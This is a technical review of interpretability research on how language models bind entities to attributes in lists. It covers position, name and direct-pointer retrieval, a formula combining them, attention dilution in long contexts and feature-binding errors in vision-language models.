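The researchers tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters: three from the Gemma 2 family, four from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama 3.1. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. Two of the models did eight more, including tasks about laboratory experiments, sports events and Python dictionary entries. The lists had up to 20 groups. In the full experiments, the place, the name and the direct pointer could each lead to any group, in any combination, so the researchers could also measure how the three interact.

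### Place works at the ends of the list

With 20 groups, when the copied state indicated the place of the first or last group, the model almost always answered with the item in that group, even though the name and the direct pointer led elsewhere. When it indicated a place in the middle of the list, that place determined the answer in only about 20% of cases. The name and the direct pointer showed roughly the reverse pattern, with more influence in the middle of the list than at the ends. These results held across all nine models.

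A share of 20% is still well above the 5% that random choice among 20 groups would give. Place also had some influence on the answers that matched none of the three predictions. As position confusion predicts, these came mostly from groups near the indicated place and became rarer with distance. If the copied state indicated the tenth group, for example, the model would be more likely to answer with the ninth or eleventh item than with the third.

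However, these answers come from runs in which the researchers made the three signals conflict, so they are not ordinary mistakes. In a normal list the signals agree, and according to the slides, accuracy stays above 98% as the number of groups grows, even though the model relies less on place. In swaps where place agreed with the name or with the direct pointer, the model consistently gave the answer that the two shared. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the signal for place is blurred in the middle of long lists, but they do not show that this blur causes many errors in the models tested, because the other two signals usually make up for it.

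In another experiment, the researchers removed that help by changing the counterfactual prompts so that the item a pointer led to was missing from the original list. For instance, they replaced "Ann" with "Max", a name the original list doesn't contain, so a search for the name finds nothing. The model then relied on place alone, and its answers were scattered around the indicated group. A model whose pointers were too weak to find the right item would presumably make the same mistakes on ordinary lists, but the study did not include a model that often failed at the task.

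### Longer lists blur the middle places

Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for every list length from 3 to 20 groups. At every length, place controlled the answer best at the start and end of the list. Its influence in the middle fell steadily as the list grew. Longer lists also contain more tokens, but the pattern stayed much the same when the researchers padded the shorter lists to the length of the longest.

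This helps explain why earlier studies could describe retrieval by place alone. A list of two has no middle group, a list of three has one, and a list of 20 has 18. The same finding also fits the experiment in which Dai and colleagues moved a state along the order direction in steps. In their example of seven objects, the model repeated the third and skipped the fourth, the exact middle of the list.

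The researchers also tested whether a group's place in the list can be identified from the model's activations. They trained linear probes on the states of entity tokens and of the last token, for lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. The probes separated the first and last groups easily, but the states for the middle groups overlapped, more so in longer lists. Some of the decline with list length is expected, because identifying one of 20 places is harder than identifying one of five. The difference between the ends and the middle of the same list is better evidence that the middle places are poorly distinguished, since the number of possible places is the same for every group. A linear probe can also miss information stored nonlinearly, though the swaps suggest that the model has trouble using that information too.

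The study does not establish why the last group stands out. A model marks each group before it reads the rest, so the reason can't be a special mark for being last. One possible reason is that end groups have a neighbour on only one side. If the model places the nineteenth of 20 groups slightly too late, it will choose the twentieth, but if it makes the same error with the twentieth, there is no later group to choose. The last group is also nearest to the question, which favours it in models whose attention weakens with distance.

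### Why a model needs a direct pointer

The lexical mechanism works only if the answer comes after the item in the question. To answer "What does Ann love?", a model can use the following steps:

1. At "pie", an attention head copies the name "Ann" from earlier in the clause into the residual stream. The name serves as an address.
2. At the question, the model passes the name "Ann" on to the last token, where it serves as a pointer.
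3. A head at the last token finds the token with the matching address and retrieves "pie".

The question "Who loves pie?" reverses the direction. The answer is now "Ann", which comes before "pie", so its state cannot hold "pie" as an address. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model uses a direct pointer instead:

1. At "pie", a head copies a pointer to "Ann" from the token "Ann".
2. At the word "pie" in the question, a head finds the earlier "pie" in the list and copies the pointer stored there.
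3. The pointer moves to the last token of the question.
4. A head at the last token follows the pointer to "Ann" in the list and retrieves the name as the answer.

The mechanism is reflexive because the pointer starts at a token and leads back to it. It requires one more retrieval than the lexical mechanism, because the model must first copy the pointer from the list to the word in the question. The model can still use place in either direction, since "Ann" and "pie" can both carry a mark for the second clause.

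The swaps showed this difference. In nine of the ten tasks, a group has three items, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and the question mentions two of them and asks for the third. When the question asked for the first item, the model used the direct pointer to supplement place. For the last item, the model relied mainly on the names of the other two. For the middle item, it used both the pointer and the names, as one would expect, because one of the items in the question comes before the middle item in the clause and the other comes after it.

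### Testing whether the direct pointer is a copy of the answer

The four-group design has a weakness. In the example, the direct pointer leads to "pie", which is also the right answer to the counterfactual question. If the model answers "pie" after the swap, the copied state may have held either a pointer to "pie" or "pie" itself.

To test whether the swapped state carries a copy of the answer or a pointer to it, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual prompt so that its answer, such as "cod", does not occur in the original list. A copy would still make the model answer "cod", but a pointer would have nothing to point to. In Gemma-2-2B, swapping the state at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", but swapping it one layer later, after retrieval, did. The second result rules out the explanation that the model suppresses any answer missing from the text.

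A further test used the original prompts, which do contain the answer, but blocked attention from the last token to the answer. Blocking it at the usual layer stopped the model from giving the answer the pointer led to, but blocking it a layer later made no difference. So up to that layer, the last token holds a pointer that the model still needs attention to follow.

### Where each signal is stored

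Swaps at the last token show what a model uses for its search, but not what it has stored in the list. For this, the researchers swapped the states of the answer tokens in lists of two. In one original prompt, the pen is in box A, the ball is in box Q, and the question asks for the ball's box. They designed three counterfactual prompts, each of which changes one kind of information:

- To test place, the counterfactual prompt lists the ball in box Q first and the pen in box A second. The state at "A" now belongs to the second group. If the researchers copy the states of "A" and "Q" into the original prompt and the model uses their marks for place, it should answer A.
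- To test names, the counterfactual prompt keeps A first and Q second, but puts the ball in A and the pen in Q. The state at "A" now carries the name "ball" as its address, and a model that searches by name should answer A.
- To test the direct pointer, the question asks what is in box Q. The counterfactual prompt has the pen there, so the copied state at "Q" carries a pointer to "pen", and a model that follows it should answer "pen".

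In Gemma-2-2B, the entity tokens carried the place and name signals in layers 12 to 19 and the direct pointer signal in layers 6 to 12. The direct pointer needs an extra step, which fits with its signal appearing in earlier layers.

Feng and Steinhardt concluded that the state at an attribute holds no information about its owner that affects the answer. The lexical mechanism seems to contradict this, since it needs the name at the attribute's token. But Feng and Steinhardt tested lists of two, where place in the list alone can control the answer. A copied attribute could therefore have brought the wrong name with it without noticeably changing the answer.

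Gur-Arieh and colleagues also blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace how the signals move. For a question such as "Which box is the medicine in?", blocking attention from the last token to "medicine" in layers 11 to 16 lowered accuracy from 98% to 37%. Blocking attention to the token after "medicine" as well lowered accuracy to 8%, while blocking attention to that token alone lowered it by only one percentage point. The last token therefore gets most of the information it uses from the word in the question that names the item, and the next token holds a partial copy.

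They then blocked attention from that word to the list. When the model needed the direct pointer, blocking the word's access to its earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. When the model could use the name, blocking the word's access to every entity token in the list, in every layer, still left accuracy at 90%. The model doesn't need to look back at the list for the name, because the name is already in the question. The 90% result also suggests that the name alone is enough for most correct answers when the answer comes last in its group, though some information about place may have reached the question through other tokens.

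### A formula for combining the three

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the interaction in a formula that predicts a score for every group in the list:

score of group i = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] × 1(i = i_L) + w_ref[i_R] × 1(i = i_R)

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups indicated by place, name and direct pointer. N(i; i_P, σ²) is the height at i of a normal curve centred on i_P, with standard deviation σ. This term gives the group indicated by place the highest score and its neighbours slightly lower ones. 1(i = i_L) is 1 for the group that contains the name and 0 for all others, so the name raises the score of only that group. The direct pointer also raises the score of a single group. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

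The width of the curve depends on the indicated place. With n groups in the list,

σ = α × (i_P/n)² + β × (i_P/n) + γ

A quadratic σ can be small at both ends of a list and large in the middle. If α is −12, β is 12 and γ is 1, σ is about 1.6 for the first of 20 groups, 4 for the tenth and 1 for the twentieth. When fitted to questions about the middle item of a group, σ was small at first, grew, and then shrank towards the end. The weights of the two pointers were lowest at the start of the list, flat in the middle and somewhat higher at the end.

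The researchers estimated the weights from Gemma-2-2B's answers on lists of 20 groups. i_P, i_L and i_R can each take 20 values, which makes 8,000 combinations. The researchers ran 150 swaps for each combination (1.2 million in total) and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the formula on 70% of the combinations and divided the rest between validation and a final test. If each pointer has its own weight for each of the 20 places, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers, which is few for 8,000 distributions of 20 probabilities.

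They measured fit with Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 when the predicted and actual probabilities are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. The table shows results on a task about musicians, split by whether the question asks for the first, middle or last item of a group.

| Terms in the formula | First item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place, name and direct pointer | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
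| Same, with the measured curve for place instead of a normal curve | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Same, with place raising only one group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No place | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No name | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No direct pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Normal curve for place only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Name only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Direct pointer only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Place only, with all the probability on one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
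| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula's predictions have an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities. The older view, that the model picks the group at the indicated place, scores 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. The measure penalises a confident prediction heavily when the model spreads its answers. If the model puts 20% of its probability on the indicated group and the prediction puts 100% there, the similarity is 0.39, wherever the other 80% goes.

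More than half of the improvement in similarity from 0.44 to 0.95 comes from allowing the signal for place to spread to neighbouring groups, since the formula with only a blurred place has an average similarity of 0.76. The pointers account for the rest. Leaving out the name makes almost no difference to questions about the first item but lowers the similarity to 0.75 for the last, and leaving out the direct pointer does roughly the opposite, which agrees with the argument from word order.

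The 95% agreement the researchers report compares average probabilities over 150 swaps, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. Averaging can also hide the source of the blur. The model may give similar scores to a broad range of groups on every list, or it may give one group a much higher score each time, but a slightly different group from list to list. Both would produce a wide curve after averaging. In the first case the right group could still score highest on every list, while in the second a neighbour would often score highest.

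Because the formula adds three separate terms, it also cannot exactly reproduce some of the interactions that the researchers observed. When the name and the place led to nearby groups, the name had more influence than usual and the place had less. When the name and the direct pointer led to nearby groups, the direct pointer suppressed the name's influence. The formula's fit shows that these effects make little difference on average.

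The formula had similarities between 0.92 and 0.95 when refitted to a sports task and to Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen depended more on place than Gemma did. Leaving out the direct pointer for questions about the first item lowered the similarity to 0.86 on Qwen's music task, but to 0.69 in Gemma. Because the formula was refitted each time, these results show that its form suits different models and tasks, but not that a single set of weights would work for all of them.

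### How a wider curve weakens place

A numerical example shows the effect of σ. Suppose that w_pos is 10 (an illustrative value), the right answer is in the tenth of 20 groups, and the pointers contribute nothing. If σ is 1, the normal curve has a height of 0.399 at its centre and 0.242 one step away, so the right group scores 3.99 and each neighbour scores 2.42. The softmax turns this difference of 1.57 into odds of e^1.57, or about 4.8 to 1, in favour of the right group over each neighbour.

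If σ is 4, the curve is lower and flatter, because the area under it stays the same. The right group scores 0.997 and a neighbour 0.967. The difference of 0.03 gives odds of about 1.03 to 1, so the model barely favours the right group over the one next to it.

The table also shows the probability that the softmax assigns to the right group out of all 20, first using place alone and then with a pointer of weight 5 to that group.

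| σ | Odds against one neighbour | Probability from place alone | Probability with a pointer of weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 57% | over 99% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 17% | 97% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 8% | 93% |

For a wide curve, the difference between the right group's score and its neighbour's is roughly w_pos / (5σ³), so doubling σ makes it about eight times smaller. A moderate increase in blur can therefore turn place from a useful signal into one little better than guessing, and increasing w_pos is an inefficient remedy.

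The right group still has the highest score even when σ is 4, so the blur, like overlap between binding vectors, does not cause an error by itself. But its lead is only 0.03, so almost any other influence, such as a slight preference for recent items or common words, could reverse it.

The last column shows why a model can stay accurate on long lists. A pointer of weight 5 multiplies the odds of its group by e⁵, or about 148, far more than place contributes at σ = 4. The pointer's strength also explains why place looks so weak in the swaps. If the same pointer leads to the third group while place indicates the tenth, the third group gets 85% of the probability and the tenth about 1%. In a normal prompt, both lead to the tenth, and the model is right 93% of the time.

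### What list templates leave out

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked whether the results depended on the exact wording of their lists. For two tasks, they wrote 12 versions of each clause, such as "the ball was left in box Q" and "the ball ended up in box Q", and chose one at random for each group. The mixture of mechanisms stayed the same. Adding filler between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism.

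These changes make the text more varied, but each item still occurs only once in the list, and each clause still states one group. Real documents often repeat a name, replace it with a pronoun, or spread facts about one person over several paragraphs. A search by name would then find several tokens, and it is less clear what would count as a fact's place.

The form of the question may matter too. The lexical mechanism may partly be phrase matching, which Dai and colleagues avoided in their 2026 study by asking for analogies rather than asking direct questions. If so, a smaller share of answers would depend on names, and a larger share on place, when the question does not repeat the wording of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test such questions.

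Static lists also leave out updates. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied prompts that describe a rabbit in box R, a sock in box S and a toy in box T, followed by an instruction to swap the contents of R and S. The correct answer for box R is then "sock". The model could update its record of both boxes when it reads the instruction, or leave the record unchanged and apply the swap only when a question requires it.

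Their interchange interventions on four Gemma and Llama models supported the second option. Information about "sock" went directly from its original place in the list to the end of the prompt, without passing through an updated state for box R. Swapping activations at the end of the prompt also changed the answer more than swapping them at the end of the instruction. The model seems to change the pointer and leave the stored pairs unchanged.

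In Gemma-2-9B, Oh and Demberg identified 38 of the model's 672 attention heads that together answered 89% of questions correctly. Random sets of the same size answered 34% correctly, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three objects. They then copied the attention pattern of one group of these heads from a second prompt, in which the answer was at a different place, into the original prompt. The score of the object at that place in the original list rose by 6.79 logits. In a control, the second prompt had different objects but the answer was at the same place, and the score of the second prompt's answer rose by only 0.26 logits. The attention of these heads therefore determines which place in the list the model reads the object from.

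The same pointer-based retrieval thus works for one kind of update. The main test had only three boxes and one swap, but the pattern persisted when the researchers added boxes and a distracting second swap. The circuit analysis also doesn't show whether the pointer that changes is a place, a name or a direct pointer, because the researchers didn't design the prompts so that the three would lead to different boxes.

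## Attention spread over a longer context

The softmax formula shows how large attention dilution should be. Suppose a head reads n tokens, the right one scores Δ higher than the rest, and the n − 1 rivals all have the same score. The rivals' common score then cancels, which leaves

weight on the right token = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

With a margin Δ of 5, e^Δ is about 148, so the right token gets as much weight as 148 other tokens combined. It gets 0.89 of the weight among 20 tokens and 0.43 among 200. To keep its weight steady, e^Δ has to grow in proportion to the number of other tokens, so Δ has to grow with the logarithm of that number.

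| Tokens read | Weight with a margin of 5 | Margin needed for half the weight | Margin needed for 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89% | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 43% | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 2,000 | 7% | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 20,000 | 0.7% | 9.9 | 12.1 |

In this formula, n is the load only if the head reads one token per pair and ignores everything else. If the text also contains m filler tokens, and the right token beats each of them by a margin Δf, the weight is

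1 / (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−Δ) + m × e^(−Δf))

With 20 pairs and a margin of 5, the right token gets 89% of the attention weight. Adding 10,000 filler tokens lowers this to 84% if the margin over the filler is 12, to 63% if it is 10, and to about 1.5% if the filler scores as high as the other pairs. The effect of a longer text therefore depends mostly on how low the head scores the added tokens.

A small weight on the right token, like overlapping marks or a blurred place signal, doesn't cause an error by itself, because that token still has the highest weight in all these examples. But the small weight makes it easier for other noise to change the answer.

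### How sharp attention can be

*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result that doesn't require competing tokens to match the right token's score. If c competing tokens score within Δ of the right token, the right token's weight cannot exceed 1 / (1 + c × e^(−Δ)), whatever the other tokens score. If a constant fraction of the tokens in the text score that close, the weight on the right token shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

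A model cannot prevent its attention from spreading by raising its margin indefinitely. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, show that a transformer with a finite vocabulary can only produce attention scores within a bounded range. If δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among n tokens, no token can get more than e^δ / n of the weight. Every head must therefore spread its attention if the text is long enough.

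The proof does not give a specific length, so the researchers measured δ in Google's Gemma 2B and 7B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average across heads was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. With a gap of 5.7, a head can give at most about 7% of its weight to any one of 4,000 tokens. But the largest gaps were 14.8 and 32.7, and a head with either gap could put almost all its weight on one token. At this length, dilution therefore tightly limits an average head in these models but not the sharpest ones. A model can sharpen its heads with larger parameter values, though Veličković and colleagues warn that this makes a wrong token more likely to score highest.

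Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, tested the formula on an attention layer with weights set by hand, which rules out poor training as a cause of failure. In a task based on the card game SET, the layer had to decide whether any two cards on the table would form a set with the one card in hand. The layer began to make mistakes at 48 table cards when its sharpness was tuned for 8, and at 256 when it was tuned for 32. When the sharpness grew with the logarithm of the number of possible card pairs, the layer made no mistakes on tables of up to 364 cards.

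The Qwen models and YaRN, a method for extending the length of text a model can read, already rescale attention scores in a similar way. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified model in which the right factor is log n. Smaller factors make all the tokens' vectors collapse onto one direction, and larger ones stop tokens from exchanging information. They offer this as a justification for the rescaling in Qwen and YaRN.

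Other analyses had found factors ranging from (log n)^(1/2) to (log n)^2. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, attribute the disagreement to differences in how many competing tokens score close to the top. A factor that suits ordinary text may therefore be too small for a list of near-identical entries. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) studies retrieval from contexts of up to a million tokens, and one of its remedies is to multiply the scores by a tuned constant and the logarithm of the collection's size.

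### What measurements of attention show

No one seems to have published a measurement of how attention on the right attribute changes as the list of entity-attribute pairs grows. The closest evidence comes from other retrieval tasks.

If the formula holds, 1 divided by the weight on the right token should rise linearly with the number of other tokens. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports linear fits that explain 91% to 94% of the variance for a target one, two or three places back in the sequence. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp at those sizes but spread out as they doubled the number of items. When they asked Gemma 2B for the largest number in a list, attention in its first block also became more diffuse as the list grew.

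These results show that attention spreads, but not that the spreading causes wrong answers. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) recorded both the attention on the relevant statement and the model's error in each of 126,473 trials. Liu tested five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on texts ranging from 512 to 32,000 tokens. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end. The rest of the text was either neutral material (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or more statements of the same form about 51 different nouns.

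Neutral filler had almost no effect on accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96% to 99% of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of it. Three other models stayed at or near this level up to 4,000 tokens, while the fifth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% at 2,048. When statements of the same form replaced the neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 11–21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of this loss came from texts in which another statement gave the river a different code. At lengths up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without such a conflict and 25% to 52% with one.

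Liu measured attention in the eight heads that attended most to the relevant statement when it was the only text. Across the models, these heads gave the statement 51% to 77% of their attention when it was alone, but only 17% to 31% when it was among statements of the same form. This share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the model's error, while the logarithm of the text's length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, errors were rare until the share fell to about 35%, then rose steeply.

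This supports the formula with separate margins for rivals and filler, since thousands of low-scoring tokens mattered less than a few high-scoring ones. It is weaker evidence that dilution causes binding errors. Liu did not test whether changing the attention weights changed the answers, and in texts without a conflicting code the weight explained only 2% to 10% of the variance in error. An ordinary binding list has no such conflicts because each name occurs once.

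*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that, across models, the rate at which attention degrades does not predict retrieval accuracy. Raising the attention on function words, such as "the" and "of", by 16% to 24% had no effect on GPT-2 or a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Those words are not the answers, so this doesn't test whether more attention on the right token would help.

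Experiments that hide filler from the model do not test dilution, because hidden tokens have an attention weight of exactly zero. In the 2025 paper *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du and colleagues blocked attention to the added tokens but kept counting their positions, and performance still fell. Liu found the same in the secret-code test, where Qwen2.5-1.5B answered only 48% to 54% correctly with 32,000 hidden tokens, about half its accuracy with the same filler visible. The likelier cause of these drops is the long gap in position numbers, which does not occur in training.

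### Filler between the pairs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler to their binding lists to test whether the number of groups or the length of the text determines which of the three retrieval mechanisms a model uses. They wrote 1,000 filler sentences that contained nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact".

In one test, researchers padded lists of 3 to 19 groups to the length of a list of 20. The padded lists behaved much like the same lists without padding, whereas they would have behaved like the list of 20 if length were responsible. Within this range, the number of groups therefore matters more than the length. The range is narrow, though, because 20 short clauses take up a few hundred tokens at most.

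The researchers then tested Gemma-2-2B on lists of objects in boxes, with up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups, which brought the text to 10,000 tokens. The mixture of mechanisms hardly changed over the first tenfold increase in length. After that, the name in the question had less influence on the answer, and the place had slightly more.

The place signal became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, it had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half. Its share of the answers could still rise because the swaps measure the signals' relative strength, and the name signal had weakened more.

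Dilution may contribute, since a head that searches for the token linked to "Ann" has to pick it out from 10,000 tokens. But filler reduces the attention weight available to every search, whether for a name or a place, in early and late groups alike. Dilution alone does not explain why the name was affected more than the place, or early groups more than late ones.

### Filler between the list and the question

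Ravulapalli and Chadha placed unrelated filler between the list of pairs and the question. With eight pairs and no filler, eight models had a median recall of 0.54 (range 0.27 to 0.96). With 256 tokens of filler, the median fell to 0.20 (range 0.10 to 0.31). A model that remembered the eight obligations but not their owners would score 0.125, so the models had lost most of their ability to match obligations to owners. The models with the best recall without filler did not reliably lose less of it.

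Filler also lowered recall of a single pair, when there was no other pair to confuse it with. Across the 12 models with full recall curves, 256 tokens of filler lowered the one-pair score by a median of 0.137. The drop was 0.016 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.538 for Pythia-410M.

A fall in K50 can therefore have two causes. Filler may make a model worse at retrieving anything from the list, or it may make recall decline faster as pairs are added. Ravulapalli and Chadha separate them with an identity. Let C be the one-pair score without filler, C_f the one-pair score with filler, and g the share of above-chance performance on one pair that survives:

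g = (C_f − 0.04) / (C − 0.04)

Then, for recall with filler at any load n,

(recall − 0.04) / (C − 0.04) = g × (recall − 0.04) / (C_f − 0.04)

The left side compares recall with the model's performance on one pair without the filler. The fraction on the right compares recall with the model's performance on one pair with the filler, so it isolates the effect of load. The identity holds because C_f − 0.04 cancels.

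Suppose that filler lowers a model's one-pair score from 0.94 to 0.76, which makes g equal to 0.8, and has no other effect. With a K50 of 10 and a slope of 1, K50 stays at 10 when measured against the new one-pair score but falls to 6 when measured against the old one, even though added pairs do no more damage than before. If g falls below 0.5, the model scores below the old midpoint with a single pair, so K50 is undefined on the old scale.

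Adding 256 tokens of filler cut K50 to a median of 0.535 of its original value when scores were measured relative to the one-pair score without filler, and K50 fell in 10 of 11 models. When scores were measured relative to the one-pair score with filler, the median was 0.963 and K50 fell in only 5 of 9 models. The slope of the curves did not change in a consistent direction. A moderate loss on one pair is enough to explain the larger drop. If filler reduces the one-pair score to 85% of its former value (g = 0.85), the logistic formula puts K50 on the no-filler scale at 70% of its former value if the slope is 1 and at 49% if it is 0.5.

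On this evidence, filler mostly lowers the whole recall curve without changing its shape. Ravulapalli and Chadha regard that as possible but not established, and their eight-pair results fit it poorly. A loss of 0.137 from a one-pair score of about 0.95 gives a g of roughly 0.85. If filler had no other effect, a recall of 0.54 on eight pairs should fall to about 0.47, but the median fell to 0.20. The two medians come from different sets of models, so the comparison is only suggestive. For a proper test, Ravulapalli and Chadha propose predicting each model's recall with filler from g and its original curve, then checking whether the predictions go wrong as the load rises.

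Filler may also do more harm on longer lists. With one obligation in the text, even a faint signal from it can outweigh 24 candidates that never appeared. With eight pairs, the same signal also has to outweigh seven other obligations from the list.

### Why the filler results differ

Gemma-2-2B kept nearly the same mixture of mechanisms when the context grew tenfold, while the models that Ravulapalli and Chadha tested lost most of their binding after 256 tokens. These results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report which signal determines the answer after a swap, and a model could keep using the same signals while making more mistakes.

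The position of the filler probably matters too. Filler between the groups leaves the last group next to the question, while filler after the list separates every pair from the question by at least 256 tokens. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that recall was best for early pairs, but they did not find the second peak for late pairs that Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results would suggest. They mention the filler block as a possible reason but did not test it separately.

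The studies' models differ at least as much as their designs. Gemma-2-2B is an instruction-tuned model from 2024, whereas many of Ravulapalli and Chadha's models are older and not instruction-tuned. The choice of model can matter a lot. In their experiments, the same filler barely affected one-pair recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B but cut it by about half in Pythia-410M. In Liu's tests, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B could also find a single statement among 32,000 neutral tokens.

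The wording of the prompts may also contribute. Ravulapalli and Chadha's query does not repeat the wording of their list, so the model can't find the answer by matching a phrase. Liu's query repeats the relevant statement word for word up to the code, which makes phrase matching easy. The kind of filler also matters. On multiple-choice questions, Liu found that 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B only from 59.1% to 57.5%, but the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

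### Lost in the middle

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models retrieved information less accurately from the middle of a long text than from its beginning or end, an effect they called "lost in the middle". According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, the effect appeared in models with context windows of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

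Dilution alone cannot produce a dip in the middle. The softmax formula includes the number of rival tokens and their scores but not the position of the right token, so extra text should harm all positions equally. For a dip to appear, the margin must be smaller in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest a possible explanation: in long texts, the name signal weakens, and the model has to rely more on a place signal that is least precise away from the ends. However, filler did not produce a symmetrical dip in Gemma-2-2B, where the place signal stayed stronger in the second half of the list.

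Long-context tests from 2025 and 2026 cover more than position, but many change several things at once. A 2025 report by Hong and colleagues at Chroma found that 18 leading models got worse well before their texts reached the maximum length, a decline they named "context rot". Liu argues that such tests change the text's length and content together, so they can't show which is responsible. Another 2025 benchmark, NoLiMa, removes the words shared by the question and the relevant passage. Accuracy then falls faster with length, as one would expect if models depend on matching names or phrases.

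Bansal and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters a single faulty line of code among 5 to 10,000 lines. Accuracy fell sharply as the surrounding code grew. Letting the models write out their reasoning first helped on short inputs but hardly at all on long ones. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to dilution, and argue that a generated token can pass on information from the faulty line only in proportion to the attention it gives that line. But the added code resembled the target, so the test does not isolate the effect of length.

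*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) held the context length fixed, at up to 128,000 tokens, and varied the text around a relevant passage. Hard distractors were passages on the same topic that did not contain the answer, and easy ones repeated a few sentences about the colour of the grass and the sky. Three models with 7 to 80 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets. Accuracy dropped steeply when the first 10% of the distractors became hard, and much less after that. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, that first 10% caused 58% of the total drop.

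The softmax would produce this shape. Gao and colleagues give an example in which the relevant passage scores 9, a hard distractor 8 and an easy one 1. With 100 easy distractors, the relevant passage gets 97% of the attention. If ten of the 100 are hard instead, it gets 21%, and if all are hard, 3%. Most of the loss comes early because a few hard distractors together get more attention than the relevant passage.

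Gao and colleagues also found that filtering out distractors helped mainly because it made the text shorter. This is compatible with Liu's finding that added length does little harm. Shortening a text full of passages about the same topic also removes competing passages, and Liu's neutral filler contained very few of those.

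## Similar, overwritten and shuffled entries

A list can get harder for a model to use even if the number of pairs stays the same. This can happen when names or attributes are similar, when a later line replaces what an earlier line stated, or when facts about one person are scattered among facts about others. The wrong answers help identify the cause, because crosstalk and position confusion should produce another entry's attribute, while severe attention dilution could also produce an answer that isn't in the text.

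### Objects that share colours and shapes

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, set out the interference account for models that take images as well as text. A model could have one representation for each combination of colour and shape, such as "green triangle", or represent "green" and "triangle" separately and combine them. Separate features let it describe combinations it has never seen, but it must keep track of which colour goes with which shape. Campbell and colleagues argue that binding errors are a sign that models reuse features, since a model with one representation per combination would have no separate features to mismatch. They also warn that extra training on crowded images might remove the errors by teaching fixed combinations, which would make the model worse at generalising.

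One study tested four leading models of the time (GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) on a search task from psychology. Each image contained 4 to 50 distractors, and half of the images also contained a target, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the target was a green circle among red circles, the models were always right, however many circles there were. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and much less often as the number grew.

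The number of objects therefore mattered only when no single feature identified the target. But a model can find a green circle among red ones by checking whether anything is green, which doesn't require binding. The comparison shows that having more objects increases errors when a task requires binding, but it doesn't show how the error rate depends on similarity.

A second task addressed that question by having the models list every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. The researchers counted the "feature triplets" in each scene. A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up these features might report a yellow X. The models made more errors on scenes with more triplets.

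This supports the interference account, with two reservations. First, Campbell and colleagues measured errors by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's list into the right one, so their measure includes missing objects as well as swapped colours. Second, a triplet count leaves out the simplest kind of swap. A red square and a blue circle share no feature and so form no triplet, but a model can still report a red circle.

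The models also counted objects best when each had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. Counting identical objects doesn't require matching colours to shapes, so some of the difficulty seems to lie in keeping similar objects separate.

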